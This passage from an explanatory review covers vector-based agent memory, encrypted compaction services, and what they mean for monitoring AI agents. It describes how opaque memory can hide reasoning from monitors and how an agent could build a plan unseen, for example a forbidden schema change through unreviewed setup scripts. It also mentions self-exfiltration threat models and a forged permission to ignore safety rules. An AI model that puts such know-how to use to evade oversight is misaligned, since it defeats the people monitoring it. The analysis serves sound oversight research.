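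Memory tokens may lose rules, because training often does little to reward a compressor for keeping a rule that matters only much later. *What to Keep, What to Forget* (2026), a survey of memory compaction, warns that a single vector "can silently drop the bits a future query needs". Compressors also tend to replace unusual content, such as an odd company policy, with something more common. However, a model writing a summary can leave out an old policy as no longer relevant, while a compressor trained on reconstruction is trained to keep everything it can. At a ratio of 4, the stray sentence about Mr. Tree survived as well as any other. Memory tokens at low ratios might therefore preserve rules better than a short summary does.

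### What a monitor may wrongly assume

Suppose a monitor reads the coding agent's original 6,000-token log, finds the instruction not to change the database schema and no sign of bad intent, and lets the agent continue. But the agent is working from 16 vectors that may no longer hold that instruction, so the monitor's approval may rest on information the agent lacks. If the agent then changes the schema, the monitor may mistake a memory failure for deliberate disobedience. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) cites real incidents in which agents took destructive actions after compaction had discarded safety instructions.

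The monitor can search a text summary for the sentence. To check vectors, it could ask the reader to recite the log, but the reader might produce a plausible rule that the vectors don't contain, or recite the real rule and still not follow it. A more direct check would be to copy the agent into a sandbox and give it a request that the rule forbids, much as Chen did.

It would be safer not to compress the rule. When Chen's software copied the rule word for word into the context after every summary, violations fell to zero in the main tests, and the agents still completed 99% of permitted actions. This added about 47 tokens. An agent with a vector memory could also keep its rules as text, and a monitor could then read exactly what the agent reads. But the software has to recognise the rules first. *The Compaction Cliff in Long-Running AI Agent Memory* (2026) found that searching for typical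 wording and reinserting the matches after compression recovered only about half of what was lost. Recovering the rest required labelling the rules before compression, because many are plain statements with no "must" or "never" to search for.

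## How do agents store experience as vectors, and does it help them?

Despite these losses, several research groups have built agents that keep their experience as vectors. Hu and colleagues sort vector memories by where the vectors come from:

- An extra model or module generates them. In MemGen, which Zhang, Fu and Yan introduced in 2025, an added module writes a few vectors at moments when a trained trigger calls for them.
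- The agent reuses vectors it computed earlier. LongMem saves the keys and values of past text, and a small trained network fetches them when they become relevant.
- Software transforms existing vectors into a smaller set. SnapKV shrinks the key-value cache by dropping the entries that receive little attention.

The groups overlap. FlashMem, for example, generates new vectors, but from a cache the agent already has.

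The survey also sorts memories by purpose. Working memory holds the state of the current task, and experiential memory holds what the agent can learn from earlier tasks. Agents with text memory often keep the two separate, for example with a running summary for the current task and a library of lessons from past ones.

### From screenshots to eight vectors

*Mem-W* (Zhang, Ling and colleagues, 2026) describes a vector memory that puts both kinds in one format. Its agents operate websites and phone apps by looking at screenshots and choosing actions such as clicks. At the 12th step of a shopping task, for example, an agent keeps the user's instruction, the current screenshot and the last three steps in their ordinary form. The software divides the older steps, 1 to 8, into two chunks of four and gives each chunk to the compressor.

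The agent's own encoder first turns a chunk's screenshots and actions into a series of hidden states, H. The compressor then has eight learned query vectors, Q, attend to these states, and each query gathers a different mixture of them. A final projection, P, converts the results into vectors of the length that the agent accepts as input:

Z = P( QFormer( Q + γ(y), H ) )

QFormer is a small transformer that researchers first used to connect image models to language models. The term γ(y) is a learned vector for the outcome y, which can be success, failure or unknown. The output Z is always eight vectors, however long the chunk, and the system never decodes them into text.

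Past experience goes through the same compressor. The system searches a bank of finished tasks for the five that most resemble the current situation. It compresses each into eight vectors, with the outcome label attached, while chunks from the current task get the label "unknown". Another learned vector, added to each memory token, marks whether it comes from a past task or the current one. At step 12 the agent therefore reads 40 vectors about earlier tasks and 16 about its own progress, followed by its ordinary input.

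The argument for the shared format is that training decides what kinds of notes an agent should keep, whereas designers of text memories have to decide this in advance. The design also avoids some of the problems described in earlier sections, because the user's instruction stays in text, the bank holds the original trajectories, and the compressor works from the original steps rather than from older vectors.

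Training has two stages. In the first, a teacher reads a longer stretch of the raw history, and the agent with memory tokens learns to predict both the teacher's choices and the correct recorded action. In the second, the agent attempts each task G times and gets a reward R of 1 for success and 0 for failure. The training software compares each attempt with the others:

A = R − (average reward of the other G − 1 attempts)

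It then adjusts the compressor to make the actions in better-than-average attempts more likely. This second stage favours vectors that lead to success, whether or not they describe the history faithfully. A penalty limits how far the compressor's behaviour moves from that of the first stage.

On a set of online shopping tasks, Mem-W raised the success rate of UI-Venus-1.5-8B from 18.5% to 48.5% and that of Qwen3-VL-4B from 11.5% to 40.5%. Gains were smaller on phone tests that compare single steps with recorded actions. On one of these tests, UI-Venus exactly matched the recorded action 65.1% of the time, up from 62.5%.

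Zhang and colleagues also removed each kind of memory in turn. These are the shopping results for UI-Venus:

| Memory tokens | Success rate | Average steps | Seconds per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.5% | 13.0 | 83 |
| Past experience only | 47.5% | 7.7 | 82 |
| Working memory only | 43.0% | 10.0 | 142 |
| Both | 48.5% | 8.2 | 128 |

Either kind of memory alone gives most of the improvement, which is odd because working memory had very little to store. Tasks ended after at most 15 steps, and the average run with both kinds of memory took about eight. At step 8, only four steps are old enough to compress, and remembering them is unlikely to explain a jump from 18.5% to 43.0%.

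Some of the gain may come from training rather than memory. The main text of *Mem-W* describes the agent as frozen, but an appendix describes training LoRA adapters along with the compressor. The agent without memory had no such training. The paper doesn't include an agent with the same training but no memory tokens, which would separate the two effects. It also doesn't test learning from failure much, since it describes the memory banks as collections of successful trajectories.

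### When agents write, and what training rewards

The other systems differ from Mem-W in when they produce vectors, how they choose what goes into them, and what they learn from.

| System | When it produces vectors | How it selects material | What it trains, and on what | What it keeps fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mem-W | At every step | Five similar past tasks, plus all older steps of the current one | Compressor and possibly LoRA adapters, on recorded actions and then task success | The agent's original weights |
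| MemGen | When a trained trigger fires | A module reads the current context | Trigger and writing module, with reinforcement learning | The model that reasons and acts |
| FlashMem | When attention is unusually spread out | Attention over the existing cache | A one-layer module, on correct solutions | The language model |
| ElasticMem | In advance, with no additions during a task | The ten best matches in ALFWorld, a household simulation, with 0 to 20 vectors each | LoRA adapters, budget policy and projector, on correct answers or actions | The bank and its encoder |
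| Memorilla | One stored vector after each turn, and a new set of memory tokens before the next | Attention over the entire store | Memory module, on correct answers or game rewards | The language model and the embedding model |

Hou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *FlashMem*, aimed to avoid the cost of MemGen, which keeps three versions of a model running: one to decide when memory is needed, one to write it and one to reason. FlashMem replaces the trained trigger with a measure of how widely the model's attention is spread:

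H = −(1/N) Σₕ Σⱼ aₕⱼ log aₕⱼ

Here N is the number of attention heads in the last layer and aₕⱼ is the share of attention that head h gives to position j. The formula leaves out the few positions, usually at the start of the text, that attract heavy attention regardless of their content. A high H is supposed to mean that the model is unsure which information matters. FlashMem writes memory when H exceeds the 85th percentile of values measured on sample problems.

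A small module then starts from the model's latest hidden state, attends to the keys and values already in the cache, and writes eight vectors one after another. Because the module doesn't reread the context, it adds little delay. With 64,000 tokens of context, each step took 12.3 milliseconds, compared with 10.0 without memory and 62.0 with MemGen.

FlashMem is a memory system only in a loose sense. It computes its vectors entirely from the current context, which stays in the cache in full, and it keeps no store between tasks. Anything it carries over from earlier problems is in the module's weights, which Hou and colleagues trained on solutions written by stronger models.

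*ElasticMem* (Feng, Ye and colleagues, 2026) keeps a lasting store, but the agent never adds to it during a task. Each stored text is run through a frozen language model once, and the last 20 hidden states are saved. The final one also serves as a search key. When a task arrives, the agent picks one ordinary token from its vocabulary, and the hidden state that follows becomes the search query. The token's meaning is irrelevant, but training favours tokens whose hidden states lead to useful memories.

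A small network, the budget policy, then compares the memories found by the search and decides how many vectors each one gets. A memory can get none, even if it closely resembles the query. The system takes the chosen number of hidden states from the end of each memory and passes them through a trained projector, much as xRAG does with document embeddings. When Feng and colleagues raised the limit from 20 to 40 vectors per memory and retrained the agent, success on household tasks fell from 52.9% to 48.2%. Capping the retrained agent at 20 vectors per memory raised success to 51.1%, so it had probably been giving some memories too many vectors.

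The agent searches this store with the task's objective, so it reads the same vectors at every step. The vectors contain information about how similar tasks went but not about what the agent has just tried, so the agent relies on its recent text history for that.

*MEMORILLA* (Fallahpour, Idehpour and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a log that grows as the agent works. A frozen embedding model converts each completed turn into a single vector of 2,560 numbers, which is added to the store. Before the next turn, a set of learned slots takes in an embedding of the current query and then attends to every stored vector. A projection turns the slots into memory tokens for the language model. Every old turn can contribute, unlike in a search that returns only the top ten, but they all have to share the same eight or 16 memory tokens.

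A single embedding per turn can preserve only limited detail about exact wording. On questions about books and film scripts, Memorilla scored 4.9 points higher than ordinary text retrieval on "why" questions and 7.0 points higher on "how" questions. But it scored about three points lower on "who" and "which" questions, where the answer is often a name that appears word for word in the text.

### Do vectors help more than text?

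The most informative comparison is by Feng and colleagues, who tested seven text memories and four vector memories in ALFWorld, a simulated household where an agent carries out requests such as heating an apple and putting it on the countertop. The table shows success rates over 274 episodes.

| Memory | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Best of the seven text memories | 15% | 42% |
| AutoCompressor | 14% | 22% |
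| M+, a store of vectors that the model can search | 18% | 30% |
| MemGen | 27% | 36% |
| ElasticMem | 45% | 53% |

Storing experience as vectors does not always work better than storing it as text. With the larger model, three of the four vector memories did worse than the best text memory, Mem0, which stores short written facts. With the smaller model, the vector memories MemGen and M+ did better than any text memory. A stronger model may make better use of written notes, but two models are too few to establish a trend.

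The comparison also favoured the vector memories because they started from skill cards that Gemini, Google's language model, had written about successful episodes. The text systems received the raw episodes and had to write their own notes. The cards are themselves good text summaries, so an agent might have done as well by reading them.

Feng and colleagues addressed part of this in a smaller comparison with the 7-billion-parameter model, in which text and vector versions shared the same source information and number of retrieved memories. They also gave the text version the same kind of reward training as ElasticMem:

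| Version | Success rate in ALFWorld |
|---|---|
| Text memory, trained to imitate correct actions | 38.0% |
| Text memory, trained with rewards | 42.0% |
| The same, with larger LoRA adapters | 44.9% |
| ElasticMem without its trained projector | 46.0% |
| Full ElasticMem | 52.9% |

Vectors still beat the best text version by 8 points, but almost all of this lead depends on the projector. Without it, the lead is 1.1 points, or about three episodes out of 274. The benefit seems to come from training a translation between stored states and the agent's input, and hardly at all from skipping text. Feng and colleagues report no error margins, and they caution that the text and vector versions also differ in other ways.

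ElasticMem did use less context. With the larger model, it read and wrote about 9,000 tokens per episode, compared with almost 27,000 for Mem0. LangMem, another text memory, used 9,900 but succeeded in just 34% of episodes.

Zhang and colleagues compared Mem-W with three text memories, which store reusable workflows, lessons from past attempts, or a graph of experience. Mem-W did better than all three on tasks on real websites. Its lead over CoMEM, an earlier vector memory for past experience, was smaller: Mem-W scored 20.8% to CoMEM's 16.7% on one group of tasks, and 30.1% to 28.2% on another. Because all three text memories cover earlier tasks, the comparison doesn't show whether Mem-W's working memory is better than the most natural alternative, a few sentences on what the agent has done so far in the current task.

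FlashMem does not compare its method with text memory or test it on interactive tasks. Hou and colleagues tested it on mathematics, programming, long-document summaries and some long-context questions. With Qwen2.5-1.5B, it raised accuracy from 65.1% to 70.1% on school mathematics problems and from 22.9% to 50.2% on programming problems. MemGen scored 70.5% and 55.7%. Fine-tuning the whole model on the same solutions gave only 67.8% and 38.6%, so the vectors provide a benefit that ordinary training on those solutions does not. It is hard to call this benefit recall, because a school mathematics problem is a few sentences long and the model can still see all of it. The vectors may give the model extra computation or a learned hint about how to proceed.

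Fallahpour and colleagues tested Memorilla as an agent memory in TextWorld, a collection of text adventures with up to 65 rooms and a limit of 50 turns. They used a frozen Qwen3-4B model as the agent and trained only the memory module, starting from random weights, with a reward that came mainly from winning. They measured the average success rate over three attempts and pass@3, the share of games that the agent won at least once in three attempts.

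| What the agent received | Average success | Pass@3 |
|---|---|---|
| Full text history | 0.186 | 0.250 |
| Full text history and untrained memory tokens | 0.153 | 0.225 |
| Full text history and trained memory tokens | 0.242 | 0.375 |

Trained memory tokens improved the agent's performance, while untrained ones made it worse. The agent with trained memory also spent less time circling between rooms it had already explored. The pass@3 figures are consistent with a test set of 40 games, in which case the gain over full history would be five games.

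This experiment added memory tokens to the text history, so the result doesn't show whether eight vectors could replace that history. The baseline was also weak. A run ended when the history passed 4,096 tokens, which happened in 71% of runs with text alone and 58% with trained memory. An agent that summarised its history in text could have kept playing past that point, but the researchers didn't test one.

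In a question-answering comparison with text memories, Memorilla had the highest average over eight sets of questions, 49.7 compared with 38.0 for Mem0. However, Memorilla was trained on examples from the same eight sets, while the models used with Mem0 were not. Memorilla also didn't lead on every set. On medical questions about abstracts of roughly 324 tokens, it answered 59% correctly, compared with 67% for the same model reading the text.

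None of these agent experiments compares stored vectors with a careful summary of the current work, written by a capable model and kept to a similar budget. That comparison would matter most to a developer choosing a memory for a long task.

### What is in the vectors?

A higher success rate shows that memory tokens influence an agent, but not that they hold a record of its experience. If the training tasks all reward the same habit, such as trying a new room instead of going back, the module could learn vectors that act like a fixed instruction and encourage that habit whatever the agent has done. A comparison with untrained memory tokens, as in TextWorld, can't show whether the trained tokens record experience or only encourage a habit.

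Fallahpour and colleagues tested whether Memorilla's memory tokens carry information from the stored documents. They replaced every document embedding with random noise and had the model judge factual claims true or false. Accuracy fell by 5.9 points, from 82.6% to 76.6%, so the tokens did carry information from the documents. They also tested a variant whose slots attended to the documents without first receiving the question. It scored 78.7%, and noise changed its accuracy by only 0.04 points. Training had made that variant's memory tokens useful for the task, but they barely depended on the documents.

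A similar test would be useful for any vector memory. A developer could replace the coding agent's 16 vectors with vectors made from an unrelated work log. If the agent did just as well, the original vectors were working as a general prompt. If it did worse, they must have held something specific to their log, though the test wouldn't show what.

Zhang, Fu and Yan make a stronger claim for MemGen, that it develops distinct kinds of memory without being trained to. These include planning memory and procedural memory, which is knowing how to do something, such as calling a tool in the right format. They sorted MemGen's vectors into clusters, removed the vectors near one cluster at a time, and checked which kinds of mistakes became more common. An increase in planning mistakes is evidence that the agent depends on that cluster when it plans, but it doesn't show that the vectors contain a plan.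 Removing vectors that merely prompted the model to think ahead would have the same effect. Later comparisons by Hou and colleagues and Feng and colleagues measured MemGen's scores and resource use, so they don't settle what the vectors contain.

The evidence that FlashMem's vectors help is also indirect. After the system inserted them, the model's attention was less spread out in 76.5% of cases than at the same positions in a run without memory. Averaged over all cases, the spread was about 5% lower. Hou and colleagues take this to mean that memory resolves the model's confusion. But the vectors themselves attracted a lot of attention, which could reduce the spread even if they held nothing useful.

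ElasticMem is partly interpretable because people can read how many vectors it gives each memory. When the task was to heat an apple and put it on the countertop, it gave a large share of the vectors to a memory about cooling an object and placing it on a shelf, and fewer to memories about putting things in a coffee machine or on a stove burner. This seems sensible because a shelf and a countertop are both open surfaces. Feng and colleagues point out that such examples don't show that any one memory caused the agent to succeed. The examples also show only how the vectors were divided among memories, not what the agent took from those vectors.

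*Mem-W* likewise illustrates its memory with pictures of the past trajectories that the system retrieved. These are the compressor's input.

### Small models and short tasks

All the interactive experiments described here used models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Hou and colleagues tested models with up to 32 billion, but only on questions, programming problems and summaries. Their gain on programming problems shrank from 27 points with Qwen2.5-1.5B to 4 points with Qwen3-32B, which already solved two-thirds of them without help. In ALFWorld, ElasticMem's lead over the best alternative fell from 18 points with the 3-billion-parameter model to 11 with the 7-billion one. Neither comparison isolates the effect of model size, but both give reason to doubt that much larger models would gain as much.

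The memories are also specialised. An ElasticMem agent trained on household tasks answered 62.1% of questions about long conversations correctly, compared with 84.1% for one trained on such questions. A general-purpose agent would need a memory that works for tasks its developers didn't anticipate, including tasks that depend on a file path or a user's odd rule. None of the five systems was tested on a long software project.

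The tasks were also short. Mem-W's web agents stopped after 15 steps. In the medium and hard TextWorld games, the history levelled off at about 3,200 tokens, a small fraction of a typical coding agent's history. Current models don't need to compress a history that short, and the agent never has to remember an instruction from tens of thousands of tokens earlier.

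## Do deployed agents carry memory that people cannot read?

The vector memories described so far belong to research prototypes. Commercial agents also compact their histories, and OpenAI encrypts the result it returns to customers, so they can't read it. The encrypted data could be either text or vectors. If it is text, whoever holds the key can read it once it is decrypted, but vectors would still have to be interpreted.

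### What the developer sends and gets back

OpenAI's developer documentation describes three ways to compact a long conversation. The developer can set a threshold, such as 200,000 tokens, and the server compacts the conversation whenever it grows past that length, even in the middle of a response. The developer can also request compaction at a chosen moment, or send the full history to a separate endpoint used only for compaction.

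In the last case, the developer sends the messages, the agent's tool calls and their results, and gets back a shorter context window. Its main part is a compaction item, a block of encrypted data that carries forward "key prior state and reasoning" in fewer tokens. OpenAI calls the item "opaque and not intended to be human-interpretable". The developer adds the next user message to this window and sends it back, and the model continues from the item instead of the history it replaced.

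Parts of the new window stay readable:

| Part of the conversation | Can the developer read it after compaction? |
|---|---|
| Messages and other items that the service chose to retain | Yes |
| The compaction item | No |
| Current settings for reasoning effort and output format | Yes; automatic compaction repeats them after the item |
| Tools that the developer added partway through | Only in the developer's own records; automatic compaction puts its copy inside the item |
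| Everything after compaction | Yes, except for reasoning that OpenAI encrypts separately |

Suppose the coding agent's history goes through this service. The service may return the instruction not to change the database schema as a retained message, which the developer can read. If it doesn't, the instruction may be inside the compaction item or lost, and the developer can't tell which by reading.

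OpenAI tells developers who use automatic compaction that they can drop everything before the latest compaction item to make requests smaller. A developer who keeps those messages still has the text that went into the first compaction. Later compactions are harder to follow, because each new item also has to preserve whatever the agent still needs from the previous one. Repeated compaction is common in practice. SyFI TraceLab, the website for the session logs that Zhu and colleagues collected, reports an average of 4.16 compactions in Codex coding sessions and 2.28 in Claude Code sessions. The most heavily compacted 1% of Codex sessions had about 37 or more. In Codex, 82.5% of compactions happened while the agent was working through tool calls rather than after a user message, so a person often had no natural moment to check the result.

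### Encrypted text or encrypted vectors?

Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, used to compact its history in plain text. The user typed a command, the model wrote a summary, and Codex used that summary as the input for later turns (Bolin, 2026, *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*). Codex now automatically calls a compaction service, which returns an encrypted item. Bolin, who works at OpenAI, writes that this item "preserves the model's latent understanding of the original conversation". Machine-learning researchers often use "latent" for hidden vectors, so the phrase could mean that the item contains such vectors, or it could loosely mean that the model retains the context of the conversation.

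Other details in the documentation fit text better. OpenAI repeatedly calls the output a summary and says that the developer's reasoning-effort settings apply while the model produces it, which sounds like a model writing in the usual way. If a developer adds a tool during the conversation, automatic compaction stores its definition inside the encrypted item, and the tool works again when the item comes back. If the developer then tries to select a function that isn't available, the server returns an error. These details about tools are more informative because they mean the server's software must be able to recover exact tool names, which suggests that at least this part of the item is ordinary structured data.

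gu-log's *Reverse-Engineering Codex* (2026) describes a March 2026 test by the developer Kangwook Lee. The test indicated that the item contains a text summary, written under almost the same instructions as those in Codex's open-source code. Lee suggested that the item might also carry other information, such as details of how the service compresses and restores tool results, but did not test this. The finding is nine months old, and the service now works with newer models.

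Some developers suspect that OpenAI's compaction uses vectors because it seems to preserve more than its competitors' summaries do. This is weak evidence, since a longer or better-written summary would also preserve more.

OpenAI has reasons to encrypt the memory whether or not it contains vectors, so the encryption is not evidence of vectors. Some customers require that OpenAI retain none of their data. OpenAI can meet this requirement by encrypting the memory, giving it to the customer to store, and decrypting it when the customer sends it back. gu-log suggests that OpenAI also encrypts the memory to prevent tampering. A user who could edit the summary might insert a false record that the agent had earlier received permission to ignore its safety rules.

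The size of an encrypted item could suggest whether it holds text or vectors, because encryption barely changes the length of the data. A 1,000-token summary is roughly 5 kilobytes, while 16 vectors of 4,096 numbers each are 131 kilobytes at 16 bits per number. OpenAI could hide this difference by padding the items or storing the vectors at lower precision. Testing whether an item made by one model works with a model of a different design could also help. Text would transfer easily, but most of the memory tokens described earlier work only with the reader they were trained for. Neither check would be conclusive, since an item could contain both a summary and some vectors.

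### What OpenAI can read

Bolin explains that OpenAI can decrypt the encrypted reasoning that Codex passes from turn to turn, but its customers can't. For customers with zero data retention, OpenAI keeps the decryption key but not the data. Compaction items presumably work the same way, since the server has to decrypt them before the model can use them. If so, investigators looking into an incident would need the item from the customer and the key from OpenAI.

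If the item contains text, OpenAI could also have a monitor read it when it is decrypted. The company already runs automated monitoring on GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, whenever customers use the model with tools. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), this monitor sees the model's inputs, chain of thought, tool calls and tool results. A decrypted summary would be one of those inputs, but the description doesn't specify whether the monitor receives it in readable form. If the item contains vectors, the monitor would need both access to them and a way to interpret them.

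OpenAI has begun to rely less on repeated compaction in Codex. In *GPT-6 Astra*, its announcement of the model, the company acknowledged that each compaction can lose details, such as why an attempted fix failed. Astra can instead keep notes across context windows and search earlier windows for anything the notes left out. The feature was experimental at release, and OpenAI planned to make it the default for Astra within weeks.

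This could make the agent's memory easier to oversee, because the original messages and tool outputs remain available for comparison. How much easier depends on whether people can read the notes, which the announcement doesn't specify. OpenAI still offers the encrypted compaction service to developers, including for the newer GPT-6.2 Astra.

### Anthropic's summaries and notes

Anthropic says its products compact a conversation into a text summary. According to finisky's *Context Compaction in Claude Code*, a background process in the company's coding agent keeps a structured file of notes throughout the session. When the agent needs to compact its history, it can use these notes as the summary, which saves a separate call to the model. Users can replace the template that determines what the notes cover.

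A user of the coding agent in the example could open its notes, check whether they mention the schema rule, and change the template so that future notes have a section for such rules. The notes may still be incomplete or misleading. Zhu and colleagues found that Claude Code encrypts the model's reasoning in its logs, so a customer may be able to read what the agent carried forward but not the reasoning behind it.

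The finisky account comes from outside Anthropic and describes only Claude Code. Anthropic also offers compaction to developers who build their own agents, and the readable notes in Claude Code don't show what that service returns.

### What outside evaluators can see

These differences also affect people who test models for dangerous behaviour. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, publishes Inspect, a software package for running such tests. UK AISI's *Compaction*, a page in Inspect's documentation, recommends a setting that first tries "native" compaction, the model provider's own service. If the provider doesn't offer one, Inspect has a model write a summary instead. By default, compaction starts when the conversation fills 90% of the context window.

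Native compaction is available for OpenAI's models and for Anthropic's Claude 4.6. UK AISI describes the result for both companies as a "provider-specific representation" of the conversation, which could mean either text or vectors. An evaluator who uses the recommended setting to test an OpenAI model on a long task will therefore usually be unable to read the agent's memory.

Inspect changes only what the model sees and keeps every message in its own record, so an evaluator can find the rule about the schema in the full history, locate the step where compaction happened, and examine what the agent did afterwards. But if the agent then breaks the rule, the evaluator can't tell from the record whether the compaction item had lost the rule or the agent ignored it.

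An evaluator who wants readable memory can choose Inspect's own summaries. By default, these cover the task, its current state, important discoveries, next steps and any context worth preserving. Inspect leaves the system messages and the initial input in place, so any rules in them stay word for word. The evaluator can also choose a different model to write the summary.

However, the test then uses a different memory from the one customers use. The choice of summariser strongly affected how often agents broke rules in Chen's experiments, so an agent might pass a safety test with Inspect's summary and fail with the provider's, or the reverse. Running the same tasks with both memories would measure the difference and show whether the agent acts as if its unreadable memory contains something the readable one lacks.

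Inspect also gives agents a tool for saving notes to ordinary files. With the recommended setting, it can warn an agent before compaction so that the agent can write down key decisions, file paths and next steps. People can read these files, but they contain only what the agent chose to write. If the agent also carries an opaque compaction item, nothing guarantees that the notes agree with it.

Developers decide how much of an agent's reasoning an evaluator can read. According to OpenAI's system card, Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, had access to GPT-6 Astra for three days before its release and could read the model's chain of thought on two of them. Apollo could not read the chain of thought of the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, so it compared Astra's reasoning with that of an older model. OpenAI could in principle also give evaluators decrypted compaction items.

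### The dispute over GPT-6 Astra

In September 2026, public concern about unreadable AI reasoning focused on "recurrent depth" rather than stored memory. Hashim (2026), in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, describes a report in *The Information* that Astra uses this design, also called a looped transformer. A looped transformer passes its hidden states through the same layers several times before it writes a token, so it can do more computation in each step and needs to write down less of its reasoning.

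Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that the depth of Astra's computation "is within a factor of two of GPT-4". Pachocki did not deny that the model uses recurrence, but argued that a model with such limited depth still has to write out most of its reasoning on hard problems. Some researchers were not reassured, because they think no company should weaken the monitoring of written reasoning even slightly for the sake of performance.

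OpenAI acknowledges that Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor than its predecessor's. Astra writes shorter reasoning and has more control over its form. When OpenAI instructed models to reason in a particular style, such as alternating upper and lower case, Astra complied in 60.9% of reasoning passages between 750 and 1,250 tokens long, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI found that this control increased along with the ability to solve problems without written reasoning, and it is "quite confident" that changes to the architecture did not cause the increase. Gizmodo reported that Tomek Korbak, lead author of the 2025 position paper on monitoring and now at OpenAI, also attributed the decline in monitorability to more capable models rather than to architecture.

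That explanation doesn't fully separate the two causes, since deeper computation is one way a model could become better at solving problems without writing. Outsiders can't test the explanation without knowing more about how Astra works.

Looping affects how much a model computes before it writes the next token, but doesn't by itself give the agent anything to save for a later task. A looped model can keep all its notes in English, and nearly all the prototypes in the previous section store vectors with conventional models. The Astra dispute is therefore no evidence that OpenAI's compaction items contain vectors, and proving that they contain only text would not resolve the concern about depth.

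### A proposal for disclosure

A week after Astra's release, Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) set out what AI companies should reveal about such designs. Redwood Research is a nonprofit that studies how to keep AI systems under control even if they are misaligned. Its main request is for regular reports on opaque serial depth, which outside parties would verify. It adds that companies should ideally disclose three facts about communication between agents:

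- whether agents exchange messages as vectors
- whether they store shared memories as vectors
- whether one agent receives parts of another's key-value cache

Redwood wants these facts in addition to depth because agents could pass a lot of information through shared cache entries while adding little to the total depth. A company could therefore report a reassuringly low depth for a group of agents whose communication nobody can read.

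The requests would cover general-purpose models at least as capable as the best public models of six months earlier, including research prototypes that a company uses only internally. Redwood argues that a company can abandon a design more cheaply before it has built products around it. Each company would also publish a policy explaining which designs it considers risky for monitoring, what evidence would show that a design is safe, and how it weighs monitorability against performance.

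Companies may object that their architectures are trade secrets. Redwood Research concedes that its proposal would require them to share some intellectual property, but considers the public interest more important. It also tries to limit what they would have to reveal. An outside verifier could interview employees instead of inspecting the architecture, and employees would have a way to report false statements. Companies could redact the evidence they publish, and could give depth as a multiple of an open-weight model's depth.

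The question about memory seems easier to answer without revealing much than the question about depth. A company could say that its agents store memories as vectors without explaining how it trains the compressor, how many vectors it uses or what they replace. Competitors would still learn from a bare yes that the method works well enough to use, which could be valuable while most published results come from small models. A company that uses only text would lose much less by saying so. If such companies answered and others refused, a refusal would suggest that a company uses vectors, which may give companies with vector memories a reason to resist the whole scheme.

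Pachocki's statement about Astra, which came before the proposal, shows how much OpenAI was willing to say about depth. It resembles the relative figure Redwood wants, but OpenAI has never published GPT-4's design, so outsiders cannot turn "a factor of two" into a number or check it. When Hashim asked for more detail, OpenAI referred him back to the same statement. In the system card, the company promised not to accept further losses of monitorability "beyond a limit" unless it finds new ways to show that its models are aligned. This partly matches the policy Redwood has in mind, but, as Gizmodo pointed out, OpenAI did not define the limit.

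The proposed question could also leave a gap because it covers memories that agents share, while a compaction item usually passes from one stage of a single agent's work to the next. A company could truthfully answer that its agents share no vector memories even if each keeps a private one. To cover OpenAI's service, the question would have to include any stored state that a model reads in a later step, even if the same agent wrote it.

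## Can compressed memory carry reasoning between steps without passing through text?

Compressed memory can, in principle, carry reasoning between steps without passing through text. A transformer that stores its memory as text has to put a result into words before it can build on it at a later step, and some kinds of vector memory remove that requirement. How much unwritten reasoning they allow depends on which layer the vectors come from, where the model reading them takes them in, and whether the compressor makes new memories out of old ones. Only experiments can show whether any agent actually reasons this way.

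### The argument in four premises

The argument extends the case that Korbak and colleagues made for monitoring chains of thought:

1. Many of the most harmful things an agent could do require a long plan, and making one takes many steps that each depend on the one before.
2. A model can do only a limited number of sequential steps in one forward pass, the single run through its layers that produces a token.
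3. An agent whose memory is text must put a result into words before it can reason further from it at a later step, and a monitor can read the words.
4. In an agent whose memory is made of vectors, the result of one pass can become the input to a later one without ever taking the form of words.

If all four are true, an agent with vector memory could work out a long plan without writing any of the intermediate steps in its text.

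The first premise is the least certain. Korbak and colleagues think sabotage, or an AI copying its own weights out of its developer's control, would likely take careful planning. They leave open whether the most serious harms in general require difficult reasoning. Redwood Research gives the example of an AI setting up unauthorised copies of itself on its developer's computers. The AI could consider many strategies in parallel, but it would probably have to develop and repeatedly revise one of them. Deleting a database doesn't require this kind of planning, so a monitor that relies on catching long reasoning could miss it regardless of what kind of memory the agent has.

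The second premise has some support from complexity theory. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, cite a 1987 result about Markov decision processes, a standard mathematical model of planning under uncertainty. If widely believed conjectures hold, no computation with only a few sequential steps can solve such planning problems in general, however much it does in parallel. The result concerns problems that grow without limit, so a model might still work out a short plan in one pass.

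The third premise requires only that the words be there, whether or not anyone can understand them. Korbak and colleagues expect the words to be readable because models learn to use language from human writing. They also distinguish the need to think out loud from the tendency to do so. Vector memory weakens the need, but an agent might keep describing its plans in text out of habit. Redwood Research expects models to lose this habit more easily once their reasoning no longer depends on it.

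AI 2027, a scenario from April 2025 about rapid AI progress, imagined the fourth premise in practice. In its account of March 2027, a fictional company's new agents reason partly in vectors, and their long-term memory is "a bundle of vectors instead of text". Some of the memory banks last only for one task, and others are common to all the agents that work for one company or in one type of job, such as programming.

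According to the scenario, probably no leading company had yet built reasoning in vectors into its best models, perhaps because it slows training. A model can normally learn to predict every token of a known sentence at once. If each token also depends on a vector computed at the previous token, the model has to process the sentence one token at a time.

This obstacle is much smaller for memory tokens. An AutoCompressor processes all the tokens of a segment together and waits only at the boundary between segments, so a document of 30,720 tokens in segments of 2,048 takes 15 sequential steps instead of 30,720. Passing vectors from one stage of a task to the next might therefore be practical even when passing them from token to token is too slow.

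### What could be in the vectors?

Suppose the coding agent compresses its work log every few steps. The vectors could contain three kinds of content:

- Text already in the log, such as the instruction not to change the database schema.
- Inferences that the compressor drew while reading the log. It might have worked out that the test fails because a table lacks a column, even though nobody wrote this down.
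- Plans that developed from earlier memories. The vectors from one step might record that only a schema change would fix the test. The next set might add that a setup script could make the change, and a later set that nobody reviews those scripts.

A monitor that reads the log sees the text but not the inferences or the plans. The inferences are less of a problem, because the monitor can often draw the same ones from the text. They also can't be very elaborate if the compressor had only one pass. A plan built up over many memories isn't limited to one pass, and the monitor can't easily reproduce it because each stage started from vectors that aren't in the log.

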